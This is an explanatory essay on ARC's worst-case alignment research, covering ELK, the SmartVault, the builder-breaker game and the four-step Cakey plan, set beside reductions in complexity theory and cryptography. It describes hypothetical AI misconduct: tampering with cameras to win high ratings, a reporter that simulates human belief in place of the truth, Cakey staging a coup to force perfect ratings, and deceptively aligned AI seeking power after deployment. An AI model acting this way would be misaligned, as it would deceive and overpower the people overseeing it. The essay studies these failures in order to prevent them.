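# Problem reduction as partial success in worst-case alignment research

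## Worst-case alignment research and what it counts as progress

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend. Most modern systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose parameters a computer adjusts until the outputs score well on a training task. Nobody writes the resulting program by hand or can reliably read it afterwards, so developers know how a network behaved in training but much less about why. Worst-case alignment is the search for training methods that work however a model turns out to function inside, even in unlikely cases. Researchers in this field reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails.

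Almost no alignment method survives worst-case analysis, so researchers who use it need another way to measure progress. One is problem reduction, which means showing that solving a smaller problem would also solve a larger one. Much of this work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021 and which has since moved from one problem to a narrower one several times. Researchers disagree about whether those moves amount to progress.

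### Why anyone aims for the worst case

Christiano set out the worst-case approach in *My research methodology* (2021). He wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, where an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for avoiding it depend on facts about neural networks that nobody has established, such as what they tend to learn and how that changes as they get larger. Researchers would not have to wait for those facts if they had a method that worked whatever the facts turned out to be.

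Christiano, Cotra and Xu also worry in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ARC, December 2021) that a method suited to human-level AI may break down soon afterwards. Any method that relies on people outsmarting the system has this weakness. The warning signs may come too late for researchers to invent a replacement.

The higher bar also makes some of the work easier. Thinking of one story where a method fails is usually quicker than measuring how the method behaves in practice. Researchers can also use very simple imaginary models, because a method that should always work should work on those.

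Many people find the imaginary models too simple to be informative, since no real network reasons by tidy deduction from a list of axioms. Christiano answers that powerful networks will probably contain some pieces that resemble tidy reasoning, and that he has seen no alignment method that needs messiness to work. This is a good reason to reject a method that fails on a simple model, but a much weaker reason to trust one that passes. Christiano accepts this and plans to start with the simple cases and move on to the messy ones.

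He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He also gave about even odds that no big theoretical insight is coming and that only empirical work will matter. He admitted that his hope of finding such a method came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions".

### The SmartVault

ARC's report uses a toy example throughout, in which a diamond sits in a building called the SmartVault. The building's sensors and actuators can work together in ways too complicated for a person to follow, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is a predictor, a network that predicts what the camera would record next, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People rate samples of predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted footage the second model rates highest.

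The search can go wrong because people rate plans by the footage, not by what happens to the diamond. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, gets as high a rating as a plan that keeps the diamond safe. Extra cameras help until the search finds a plan that makes the footage from all of them misleading. Christiano and colleagues also think it unwise for the owners to end up adding sensor after sensor to protect the diamond from their own security system.

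Yet the missing information is somewhere in the predictor. Suppose a robber is going to tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond, and the predictor correctly forecasts that picture. Its computation must reflect the tampering in some form, or the forecast would have been wrong. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report the information its computation reflects, including facts that its human overseers cannot check.

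The obvious first attempt is to attach a reporter, an extra part that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train it on easy scenarios, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened from the footage and the actions. They then hope it keeps answering correctly in the hard ones.

To show how that hope could fail, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The two nets describe the world with different variables. The human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor's might have a variable for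 what is at each point in space.

Two different reporters now fit the training data. The direct translator, which ARC wants, converts the predictor's variables into the human's. In the example, it searches the points in space for the diamond and reports which of the human's categories the diamond's location falls under. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person looking at them would believe, and reports that belief.

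| What happens in the vault | Used in training? | True answer to "Is the diamond still there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the diamond stays put | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | Yes | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it after clumsy, obvious tampering | Yes | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it after tampering no human could spot | No | No | No | Yes |

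The human simulator and the direct translator get exactly the same score in training. In scenario *x*, a person gives the answer *h(x)* and the direct translator gives *t(x)*. Training penalises a reporter whenever its answer differs from *h(x)*. The developers chose training scenarios that people get right, so *h(x)* = *t(x)* in all of them and neither reporter is penalised. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them while the direct translator is penalised for answering correctly.

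Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether training would produce the human simulator, and that uncertainty is enough for a worst-case researcher to reject the method.

### The builder-breaker game

What happened to the SmartVault's reporter was one round of ARC's research procedure, the builder-breaker game. The two players can be two people or one researcher switching sides. A round goes like this:

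1. The builder proposes a training strategy. Here it was to train on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a possible way for the model and the humans to work inside. Here they used different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that case, which was the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same strategy could produce instead, which was the human simulator.
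5. The builder can attack the breaker's story, by asking for more detail until a contradiction appears or by arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to look for another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy.

The breaker's story may be improbable, but it must be internally consistent. Christiano gives an example from his own work in which an AI models the world atom by atom. He found that this story contradicted itself, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes that same computer. But the same problem arose without the contradiction when the AI's model was merely stranger or somewhat lower-level than a human's.

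The failure must also be flagrant. The breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it "knows" better. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a fair test case, but a thief replacing its atoms one at a time over many years is not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the original diamond is still there. This restriction lets ARC work without a formal definition of knowledge, which Christiano and colleagues admit they do not have. They rely on human judgement instead, and say the judgements were clear-cut for the methods known in 2021.

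A commenter on *My research methodology* noticed that the procedure resembles a standard technique in programming. The aim is to establish a claim of the form ∃*x* ∀*y* *P(x, y)*: there is a training method *x* that is safe in every plausible world *y*. The technique starts with a candidate *x* and searches for a *y* that breaks it. Any *y* it finds is added to a list, and the search repeats with a new candidate that handles everything on the list. It stops when no *y* can break the current candidate. In programming, a computer can often check that no such *y* exists, but in alignment people search for *y* by thinking hard, so failing to find one does not show that none exists.

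In the same discussion, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested that the breaker could object to any method on the grounds that nobody can fully control what patterns of thought a network learns or how they play out in new circumstances. Christiano replied that this objection is only the beginning of a story. The breaker still has to say what kind of model training produced and why it does harm, and must keep adding detail until the story either stops making sense or becomes convincing. He agreed that knowing when to stop takes discretion. Shah liked the method but did not think he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions about when a story is good enough. This is a limitation, since two competent people could disagree about whether a counterexample is valid and have no proof to settle it.

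### The limit on cost

A breaker can also win by showing that a method needs too much computation. ARC compares every proposal with an "unaligned benchmark", the system that developers would train if they ignored the problem. A solution to ELK may use only slightly more computation than training that benchmark, and ideally the extra computation should grow more slowly than the amount needed to train the benchmark. The finished model must also run in similar time and do its original job about as well when nobody is asking it questions.

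If the safe version is far more expensive, somebody will have a strong incentive to deploy the unsafe one. Christiano notes that a theoretical argument might show that the extra cost is bounded without showing whether the safe system costs 1.01 or 101 times as much, which only experiments can determine.

This rule eliminates some otherwise attractive ideas. For example, developers could use AI assistants to teach people everything the predictor has learned, so that people could understand any tampering. But training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. If the same holds for the SmartVault, the assistants would require far more resources than the vault's own AI, and the breaker would win.

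### What counts short of a solution

ARC would most like the game to end with a method that works in theory and is ready for experiments. Christiano and colleagues name several lesser results they would also welcome.

The builder might reach a method with no crisp counterexamples left. People examining the model's answers would sometimes say "maybe that's a mistake", but could never point to a definite failure. The paper calls this "a very promising step", and it would give experimenters something to test.

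The breaker might instead find a test case that defeats every algorithm anyone can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible. Christiano had already described something similar in his methodology post. If all his methods look doomed, he tries to merge the separate failure stories into one general account of why alignment could be impossible, which he calls a second kind of "victory condition". Such an account could show which extra assumptions about the world any working method would need. Its value depends on who has tried to defeat the test case and for how long.

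The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would also count it as major progress if someone produced a counterexample that "cleanly captures" a fundamental difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC said nobody had done so by December 2021. It had at first thought the core difficulty of ELK was finding any scoring rule that prefers the direct translator to the human simulator. Several of its techniques then seemed to handle the simplest version of that task, but ELK remained unsolved. ARC was no longer sure whether there was one deep obstacle or just many technical ones.

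They hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving ELK or understand much better what makes it difficult.

### Reductions, and four questions to ask of them

Researchers have to choose a problem before they can play the game, and reductions help them choose. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an argument that a solution to B would yield a solution to A. In the study of algorithms and in cryptography this argument is a proof, while in alignment it is usually a few pages of prose.

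Critics often suspect that a proposed reduction is only a redescription, a restatement that makes the problem no easier to solve or test. Saying that the SmartVault's owners need only "make the reporter honest" would be a redescription. The remainder is the part of the original problem that a reduction assumes away or postpones. Closing a reduction means either solving the narrower problem B, which also solves the original problem A, or showing that B cannot be solved, which rules out only that approach to A and may leave others open.

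Anyone who wants to know what a reduction has achieved can ask four things about it.

1. Would solving the narrower problem solve the original? ARC's early guess about the scoring rule shows how easily the answer can turn out to be no.
2. Is it really narrower? A narrower problem should rule some work out, or allow a test that the original did not.
3. What does it leave over? ARC went on to concentrate on ontology identification, the special case of ELK in which the model reasons with unfamiliar concepts and the task is to match them to human ones. A special case always leaves the other cases for later.
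4. What would close it? If nobody can describe a result that would count as success or failure, the reduction can stay open for ever.

ARC's sharpest critic on these points is David Matolcsi, who was a theoretical researcher there from October 2023 to January 2025. He wrote in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that "our hardest to resolve questions often get shelved" until one further question is solved, and he thought ARC had no real traction on that question. ARC's own *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections. A researcher who had returned to ARC answered him in 2026, "I don't think this is a shell game". On this view, ARC is working on the hard part first by trying to explain systems that do nothing but compute, where it would have no excuse for failing. Christiano, now back as ARC's executive director, makes the same case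 in *Returning to ARC* (2026), where he calls the agenda "a specific and falsifiable technical bet". He gives its most ambitious goals about a 10% chance, and thinks that if the bet is a bad one, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to twelve months. One reader replied that the real difficulty is saying what people want and what would count as failure, and that alignment researchers habitually push this into some abstraction, such as a reward function, and then reason rigorously about everything else.

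## What a strict reduction guarantees in algorithms and cryptography

Computer scientists have relied on reductions since the early 1970s, and they use the word in a strict sense. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an algorithm that solves A and may call a solver for B, as a program calls a library function. Whoever writes the reduction must prove that correct answers from the solver lead to a correct answer for A, and must count the calls and the extra work. They don't need to know how the solver works, or even whether one exists.

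Finding the smallest number in a list reduces to sorting, because the smallest number is the first entry of the sorted list. In general, if problem A reduces to problem B, a fast solver for B gives a fast algorithm for A, so if A is hard, B must be hard too. A fast algorithm for A does not necessarily help with B.

The running time of a reduction matters as well as its direction. Sorting also reduces to repeatedly finding and removing the smallest number. This reduction is correct, but with *n* numbers it takes *n* calls of up to *n* steps each, or about n^2 steps, which is much slower than ordinary sorting programs.

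Fine-grained complexity is the study of how far the running times of particular problems can fall. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) defines a fine-grained reduction using a(n) and b(n), the standard running times for problems A and B. A reduction from A to B turns any algorithm for B that takes b(n)^(1−ε) steps, for some ε > 0, into an algorithm for A that takes a(n)^(1−δ) steps, for some δ > 0. Any improvement in the exponent for B therefore gives an improvement for A, though perhaps a smaller one.

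### Shortest paths and negative triangles

All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network, such as towns on a road map. The textbook algorithm takes about n^3 steps for *n* points. In negative triangle detection, every link has a weight, which may be negative, and the problem is to decide whether there are three points, all linked to each other, whose links' weights add up to less than zero. This looks much easier because the answer is a single yes or no. Trying every set of three points also takes about n^3 steps.

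An algorithm is "truly subcubic" if it takes about n^(3−δ) steps for some fixed δ > 0. *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems* (Vassilevska Williams and Williams, 2010) proved that several problems, including finding the second-shortest route between two points, either all have truly subcubic algorithms or all lack them.

One direction, reducing negative triangle detection to APSP, is simple. For every pair of points *i* and *j*, an algorithm finds the lowest-weight two-link route from *i* to *j* and adds the weight of the link back to *i*. If any total is negative, the network has a negative triangle. Researchers had known since 1971 that finding all these routes takes the same time as APSP, up to a constant factor.

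The other direction is the surprising one, because a detector that returns one bit has to produce about n^2 distances. It works in three steps:

1. Turn the distances into yes-or-no questions. Guess a length *w* for each pair and ask whether some two-link route from *i* to *j* is shorter than *w*. If the link between *i* and *j* has weight −*w*, this is the same as asking whether the pair lies in a negative triangle. Halving the range of guesses for all pairs at once soon gives the exact lengths.
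2. Make three copies of the points, for the start, middle and end of a route. Split each copy into n^(2/3) groups of n^(1/3) points. There are n^2 ways to choose one group from each copy.
3. Run the detector on the small network formed by each choice of groups. If it contains a negative triangle, record the pair (*i*, *j*), delete the link between them and run the detector again. If it contains none, move on to the next choice.

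(A detector that only answers yes or no can also locate a triangle at about the same cost, by splitting the network and testing the pieces.)

Every call in step 3 either finishes a choice of groups or deletes a link. There are at most n^2 choices and n^2 links, so a round needs at most 2n^2 calls. For a network of 1,000 points, that is at most two million calls on networks of 30 points. If the detector takes n^(3−δ) steps on n points, the round takes about n^2 × n^((3−δ)/3) steps, which is n^(3−δ/3).

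An n^2.9 algorithm for negative triangles gives an APSP algorithm that takes about n^2.967 steps (the paper lowers the exponent to 2.96). At 2.967, two thirds of the exponent's saving over n^3 is lost. Vassilevska Williams and Williams asked whether this loss is avoidable, and *The Limits of Black-Box Reductions for All-Pairs Triangle Detection* (2026) still treats removing it as a way to settle important open problems.

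### Why an equivalence was worth having

A truly subcubic algorithm exists for APSP if and only if one exists for negative triangle detection. A critic in 2010 could fairly have said that the reduction only restated the problem, since nobody had such an algorithm for either one. Nobody found one in the next sixteen years.

The result still changed what people had reason to believe. Negative triangle detection had looked likely to be sped up soon, because a version with weights on the points instead of the links already had an algorithm taking about n^2.38 steps. Once the result was known, forty years of failed attempts to speed up APSP also counted as evidence that negative triangle detection is hard to speed up. Vassilevska Williams and Williams compared this to NP-completeness, where people in many different fields turned out to have been stuck on essentially one problem.

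The equivalence also gave researchers a simpler problem to work with. To connect a new problem to APSP, they could now connect it to a yes-or-no question about three points, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams credit the equivalence with making many later reductions possible. A restatement can be useful even when it makes the problem no easier, but people have to be able to show how it is useful.

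### What happened when somebody found a faster algorithm

Researchers eventually began to assume that the lack of progress would continue. The APSP (all-pairs shortest paths) hypothesis is that no algorithm can lower the exponent in the n^3 running time by a fixed amount. The 3SUM hypothesis is the same claim about n^2 for the problem of deciding whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. Researchers then used reductions from APSP and 3SUM to argue that dozens of other problems are hard.

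In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. The running-time exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the central algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified, strengthened and extended. Claude also checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean.

They attacked 3SUM and APSP indirectly. Both problems were already known to reduce to Exact Triangle, where the three weights must add up to zero, and from there to the problem of deciding, for each link in a sparse unweighted network, whether it belongs to any triangle. Many specialists thought this last problem was among the most reliably hard in the field.

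The new algorithm solves a lopsided version, with two large groups of *n* points and a middle group of fewer than n^0.12 points. For any pair of points, one from each large group, the number of middle points linked to both is one entry in a product of two matrices. Standard fast multiplication computes all n^2 entries, which is already too slow. But the problem requires only a small share of them, so the algorithm runs an older recursive method and skips the branches that don't contribute to those entries. Most of the known reductions needed only slight changes to produce lopsided networks.

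What this gives for any other problem depends on which way its reduction runs.

| Known link to APSP or 3SUM | What follows from the new algorithms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to one of them | A faster algorithm | Finding the second-shortest route between two points |
| Reduces to one of them | A faster algorithm | Finding the largest distance between any two points in a network |
| One of them reduces to it, with no known reduction back | No faster algorithm, but the old evidence that it is hard is gone | Deciding whether any three of *n* points in the plane lie on a line |

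The last row is easy to misread. Researchers had a good argument that the three-points-on-a-line problem needs about n^2 steps, because a faster algorithm for it would have given a faster one for 3SUM. Now that 3SUM has a faster algorithm, the argument no longer supports that bound, and whether the three-points-on-a-line problem needs about n^2 steps is an open question.

The reductions were all correct, but the guess that the problems at the end of the chain were hard was wrong. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the outcome a success for their field because "reductions are also algorithms". People had written the reductions to show that problems were hard, and the same constructions ended up providing algorithms for them. This is the best case for anyone who reduces problems they cannot yet solve, since the reductions were finished long before there was a solution to use them with.

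The loss is visible here too. The exponent for Exact Triangle fell by 0.0017 and the exponent for APSP by only 0.0005, which roughly matches the division by three in the 2010 theorem. The hypotheses are false, but route planners will not run faster for now. On a network of a million points, a saving of 0.0005 in the exponent cuts the number of steps by less than one percent, and the notation hides enormous constant factors.

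### How a security proof loses strength

Cryptographers mostly use reductions to argue that something is hard. They take a mathematical problem that nobody can solve quickly, such as factoring large numbers, and reduce it to the task of breaking their system. Anyone with a working attack could then use it to solve the mathematical problem. If the problem really is hard, no such attack exists.

The digital signature scheme Full Domain Hash shows how this works. Alice has a function *f* that anyone can compute but only she can reverse. To sign a message, she applies a public hash function, which scrambles the message into a number, and then reverses *f* on that number. Anyone can check the signature by applying *f* to it and comparing the result with the message's hash.

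Suppose somebody has a program that forges Alice's signatures. A solver can use it to try to reverse *f* on a number *y* without Alice's secret. The solver runs the forger and answers its requests for hash values, giving *y* as one of the answers. If the forger then forges a signature for the message with that hash value, the signature is the answer the solver needs. But the solver has to choose in advance which request to answer with *y*. With *q* requests, it chooses correctly about once in *q* times, so a forger that succeeds with probability *e* gives a solver that succeeds with probability of only about *e/q*.

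The difference can be large. Suppose reversing *f* takes 2^128 steps on average, which cryptographers call 128-bit security. An attack that takes *T* steps and succeeds with probability *e* takes about *T/e* steps per success, and the solver built from it takes about *qT/e*. The solver must take at least 2^128 steps, so the attack must take at least 2^128/*q*. If *q* is 2^30, or about a billion, the proof guarantees 98-bit security. To guarantee 128 bits, the designers would need a function that takes 2^158 steps to reverse, which usually means longer keys and slower signing.

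A better proof can recover some of this. For the version of the scheme built on RSA, a widely used function of this kind, Coron gave a proof in which *q* counts the signatures the attacker gets Alice to produce instead of the hash values. This makes *q* much smaller, because an attacker can compute hashes alone on as many computers as they have but must get every signature from Alice. The scheme did not change, so the earlier guarantee was weak partly because its proof was weak.

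### What critics say about security proofs

Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, think people trust security proofs too much. They want cryptographers to say "argument" instead of "proof", because "proof" makes outsiders expect certainty. A security proof depends on a description of the system, a definition of what the attacker can do, an assumption that some problem is hard, and the reduction itself. They collected examples of each of these going wrong.

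In their Bluetooth example, two pairing devices send each other points on a curve, each with an *x* and a *y* coordinate, and use them to compute a secret key. Each device then displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this pairing method was secure. Nine years later Biham and Neumann published an attack that worked on every Bluetooth implementation.

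Lindell's proof was about a protocol slightly different from the one in people's phones. He had treated each point as a single object and assumed that the six-digit number depended on all of it, but in the real protocol the number depended only on the *x* coordinates. An attacker could intercept both points and change each *y* to zero, and the displayed numbers would still match. About a quarter of the time, both devices would then end up with the key zero, which the attacker also knew.

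Standards bodies generally ignore the loss in reductions when they choose key sizes, which Koblitz and Menezes also criticize. For one generator of random-looking bits, Koblitz and Menezes put realistic numbers into the best available theorem and found that it guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time was negative. They grant that a large loss may just mean that nobody has found the best proof yet. But the loss is real for some message authentication schemes, where the proof weakens by a factor equal to the number of users and researchers have found attacks that get faster by the same factor.

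Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, had already replied sharply to an earlier article by the same critics. He argues that rigour matters more in cryptography than almost anywhere else, because attackers look for whatever the designer did not imagine, and that is where the designer's intuition is least reliable. When a scheme with a proof is broken, he says, people should usually blame a bad definition of security, under which the proof was valid but established the wrong property.

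Goldreich's best argument is that a reduction can give people good reason to believe a surprising claim. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. When researchers first defined these proofs, they doubted that any existed for hard problems, and Goldreich says their existence is still counterintuitive. But such proofs do exist if some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as almost everyone in the field believes. The reduction made real progress by replacing a strange claim with a familiar one that people had spent years testing, although the familiar claim remains unproved.

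The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since Goldreich also wants researchers to state the loss in their reductions. He is more critical than Koblitz and Menezes of the "random oracle" model, which treats a hash function as if it were perfectly random, and he would abolish it. Idealised models are still a danger. *How to prove false statements? (Part 2)*, a post on the Cryptography Engineering blog, discusses practical attacks on Fiat-Shamir, a common technique for building proof systems, and warns that such models can make people confident in schemes that are totally insecure.

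Bluetooth fits Goldreich's diagnosis well, since the mistake was in the description of the protocol. But anyone relying on a proof is still exposed to this kind of mistake. It can't be detected from the reduction alone, so someone has to compare the description with the real system.

### Whether the comparison should worry alignment researchers

Christiano has compared his method with the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how somebody might learn a secret and only gradually turned those stories into definitions. A commenter on *My research methodology* asked why this comparison didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic, arguing that if proofs about well-defined systems keep missing attacks, informal arguments about neural networks should do worse.

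Christiano replied that he doubted people expect security proofs to cover every attack. He had written several proofs that ruled out large classes of attacks without trying to rule out all. He thought a layperson with some theoretical background could quickly describe attacks that the proof does not exclude for almost any practical system that has one. He suggested trying this on SSH, a standard protocol for logging in to remote computers, and guessed that a material weakness in its security proof was already known. He thought such gaps mostly remain because nobody cares enough to fix them.

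The Bluetooth case only partly supports this. Koblitz and Menezes call the attack simple, and anyone who compared Lindell's formula with the real one could have seen that the *y* coordinates were missing. Yet the attack was published nine years after the proof, even though Bluetooth ships in billions of products a year. A flaw that is easy to describe can still go unnoticed for years, which matters for worst-case alignment research because the evidence it relies on is "we tried and could not find a failure story".

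Christiano also questioned the comparison with cryptography. A cryptographer has to withstand attackers who already exist, whereas an alignment researcher is trying not to create one, and he wasn't sure the two problems work the same way. He said he might become more pessimistic if somebody took him through concrete cases of analyses failing in subtle ways. Before anyone deployed a system that could fail catastrophically, he would want proofs of whatever properties people can prove, tests on hostile inputs, and deliberate attempts to make the training go wrong.

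### What the alignment reductions are missing

The alignment problems lack the kind of fixed statement that settles whether an algorithm has found the right distance between two towns. Eliciting latent knowledge lacks even a formal definition of knowledge, and Christiano calls the general problem statement "incredibly imprecise". He suspects there is a precise problem underneath, and he doesn't think full precision is what makes theoretical problems soluble. But he concedes that most of theoretical computer science moves past this imprecise stage quickly.

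The link between the problems is also much weaker in alignment, apart from a few theorems such as those about AI debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. Christiano doesn't expect a literal proof of safety even at the end, only convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to break them. For APSP, the link had already been proved when the faster algorithm arrived, so the result followed at once. An alignment researcher who solved the narrower problem would still have to find out whether that also solved the original.

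Alignment researchers also have no way to measure how much a reduction loses. If three reductions in a row each keep a third of the saving, a computer scientist knows that one twenty-seventh is left and can decide whether that is worth having. But a reporter for the SmartVault that answered correctly 99% of the time might be nearly a solution, or it might be worthless, because the search for highly rated plans could settle on one that the reporter gets wrong.

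## Reducing alignment to eliciting latent knowledge

ARC's first reduction is from alignment as a whole to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues argued that ELK contains much of the difficulty of aligning a powerful AI. They divide alignment into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means finding a reward that people would be happy for a powerful AI to maximise. Inner alignment means making sure that training produces an AI that pursues that reward, not one that only behaves well during training. They make stronger claims for ELK in outer alignment than in inner alignment.

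### The four-step plan

In a deliberately silly example, the most efficient way to train an extremely intelligent AI is to have it bake cakes and to score each one from 1 to 10 for deliciousness. The AI, called Cakey, eventually becomes clever enough to launch a coup and set up a surveillance state that forces people to rate every cake a 10 forever. This is a failure of outer alignment because Cakey is doing exactly what its reward encourages.

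The developers would like to have Cakey's skills and knowledge without training anything to maximise cake scores. The plan for this has four steps:

1. Search for instructions that would let people bake cakes as good as Cakey's. AI assistants help the people follow the instructions. (The search is called imitative generalization, and the help from assistants is called amplification.)
2. Use ELK to make the instructions intelligible. The best ones may amount to "Run this physics simulation, it's great", which would predict the results of a plan without telling anyone what those results mean. A solution to ELK would translate the simulation into things people care about, such as whether people are alive.
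3. Have the assisted people score possible futures. They use the simulation to predict each future and the translation to ask questions about it. Futures in which people are safe and can still decide later what they want get high scores.
4. Train a reward model to imitate those scores, and use it to train a new AI, "Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey".

A coup would now get a low score because the people giving the score would know about it. The cake is only an example, and Christiano and colleagues think the same steps would work for any reward based on an action's consequences.

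Step 1 accepts instructions that nobody understands, which avoids having to teach people everything Cakey knows. But step 2 must then include making sense of the instructions. Christiano and colleagues say that every step has many potential problems, and that they came to see ELK as much of the difficulty after looking at the more obvious hard cases. This is their judgement, and they don't offer a derivation.

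### Why narrow questions might be enough

Step 3 of the plan uses only narrow elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer for anyone who knows what is happening. The AI therefore doesn't have to answer moral questions, such as how good the consequences of an action would be, and it doesn't have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases. It can also leave out important events that are so far beyond human understanding that people can't ask about them.

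People need to know why a scene looks reassuring. If a camera shows happy people, the usual explanation is that the people are happy and the camera works. But the camera could be pointing at a moving picture, the people could be actors, or tiny computers could be controlling their neurons. In each case, somebody has done extra work to make the scene look normal. The reporter doesn't have to describe that work. It may even answer that the scene came about by chance, as long as it doesn't give the usual explanation when that explanation is false.

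For example, Alice asks Bob for a random number, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain influenced a neuron. People have no better explanation than randomness for an ordinary answer to that question, so the reporter may say "randomness". Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris" because a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers such facts. People would ordinarily explain this answer by saying that Bob learned it in school, but a reporter that gave this explanation would be plainly wrong.

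Christiano and colleagues think this may be enough because a world that is going well shouldn't have many borderline cases of whether people are alive and healthy. If it is unclear whether they are, something has already gone wrong. This argument is convincing for coups and massacres, but much less so for changes that leave everyone fed and happy.

### Deferring to future selves

Answers to narrow questions can't settle whether an alien form of life matters morally, or what people should do with the distant future. Christiano and colleagues propose leaving these issues to people's future selves. This is a form of indirect normativity, where people specify a process for working out a goal instead of the goal itself.

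The process relies on the fact that people can judge the next 24 hours much better than the next thousand years. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to lock a door. It predicts two versions of its user tomorrow, one who has eaten and one who has missed a meal. The user asks what happened to each of them and chooses the one they would rather trust with later decisions, *H*₁. The AI then predicts whom *H*₁ would choose, and continues in the same way:

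user today → *H*₁ → *H*₂ → *H*₃ → … → *H*_limit

The AI takes the action it predicts *H*_limit would like most. Each person in the chain only has to judge a short stretch of life, but people far along it may have learned enough to judge the distant future. Anyone in the chain can also choose another person or a machine that they think would decide more wisely.

No AI could predict the opinions of *H*_limit in any detail, but the proposal only requires the AI to work out that future people will want to be alive and have resources. It can then keep them safe and gather influence for them to use once they know what they want. An unaligned AI with long-term plans also has to think about how to gain power and pass it on to future copies of itself, so Christiano and colleagues hope that an aligned one could reason in much the same way.

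The reduction depends on three assumptions. Keeping people safe and fairly happy must be easy enough that it doesn't get in the way of gathering resources. It must be acceptable for AI systems to do only the basics while people work out what is good. The AI and the people must also be capable of basic reasoning about the situation. Christiano calls the first two assumptions "strategy stealing", because the aligned AI copies an unaligned AI's strategy for gaining influence. If an AI with a fixed goal could gain influence much faster than one that has to keep its user's options open, the user's future self would end up with very little influence.

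Small errors could also build up along the chain. Christiano and colleagues answer that people already live with this risk, since everyone's choices today affect what kind of person they will be tomorrow. This answer is fair if the errors are accidental, but someone might be causing them on purpose.

### Manipulation that nobody would notice

Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants the world to be full of paperclips shows somebody a ten-second advert. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and devotes their time to making them. Narrow elicitation would not catch the advert's influence, because the viewer has no idea how adverts affect their values and treats the effect as noise. The chain of future selves would then approve of the paperclips.

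Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing the viewer's opinions across many possible futures. Before seeing any advert, the viewer doesn't much care which advert they see. In almost all of the resulting futures, they think a world of paperclips is a bad idea, and only the version who saw the marketer's advert disagrees. The AI could therefore discount that version's opinion without anyone understanding how the advert worked.

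They also describe a case where this goes wrong. Imagine that most mixtures of gases slowly drive people mad, in ways too subtle for anyone to notice. Averaged over all the mixtures, madness would look like the normal result of careful thought, and a sane person breathing ordinary air would look like an exception. Their proposed fix is to give more weight to conditions similar to those people are adapted to. This seems sensible, but it requires someone to judge which changes in conditions matter.

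Comparing futures also requires the AI to say what would have happened if other people or AI systems had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues think it "fairly plausible" that this problem will remain open after someone solves narrow ELK, so by their own account, solving narrow ELK might not be enough to solve alignment.

### AI that only behaves well in training

Even a perfect reward would leave inner alignment unsolved. A deceptively aligned AI earns high rewards in training but seeks power after deployment. Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey could turn out this way.

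They believe, however, that the techniques needed for ELK would probably also apply directly to deceptive alignment. In both problems, an honest model and a dishonest one can get the same score, so developers need something besides the score to make training favour the honest one. Developers might also use the search from step 1 to extract what an agent knows without ever training the agent.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) resembles the problem of deceptive alignment, but a solution to ELK might not solve deceptive alignment. Suppose researchers solved ELK by showing that translating the model's knowledge takes less computation than simulating a person. This would help against deceptive alignment only if honesty also took an agent less computation than deception.

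### Which links have an argument behind them

Much of the reduction depends on things that Christiano and colleagues hope are true.

| Link | Support in 2021 | Consequence if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| People with the right instructions and assistants can match Cakey | Hoped for, using ideas they call rough | The safe AI is less capable, so somebody has a reason to deploy Cakey |
| Scoring futures takes only narrow questions | Argued from examples | The reporter has to explain unfamiliar concepts |
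| Future selves reach good conclusions | Assumed, because people already rely on it | A safe AI helps people towards a bad future |
| Comparing futures exposes subtle manipulation | Hoped for, as their best guess | The chain approves of whatever the manipulator wanted |
| Techniques for ELK work against deceptive alignment | Hoped for, because the problems look alike | An AI with a good reward still seizes power |

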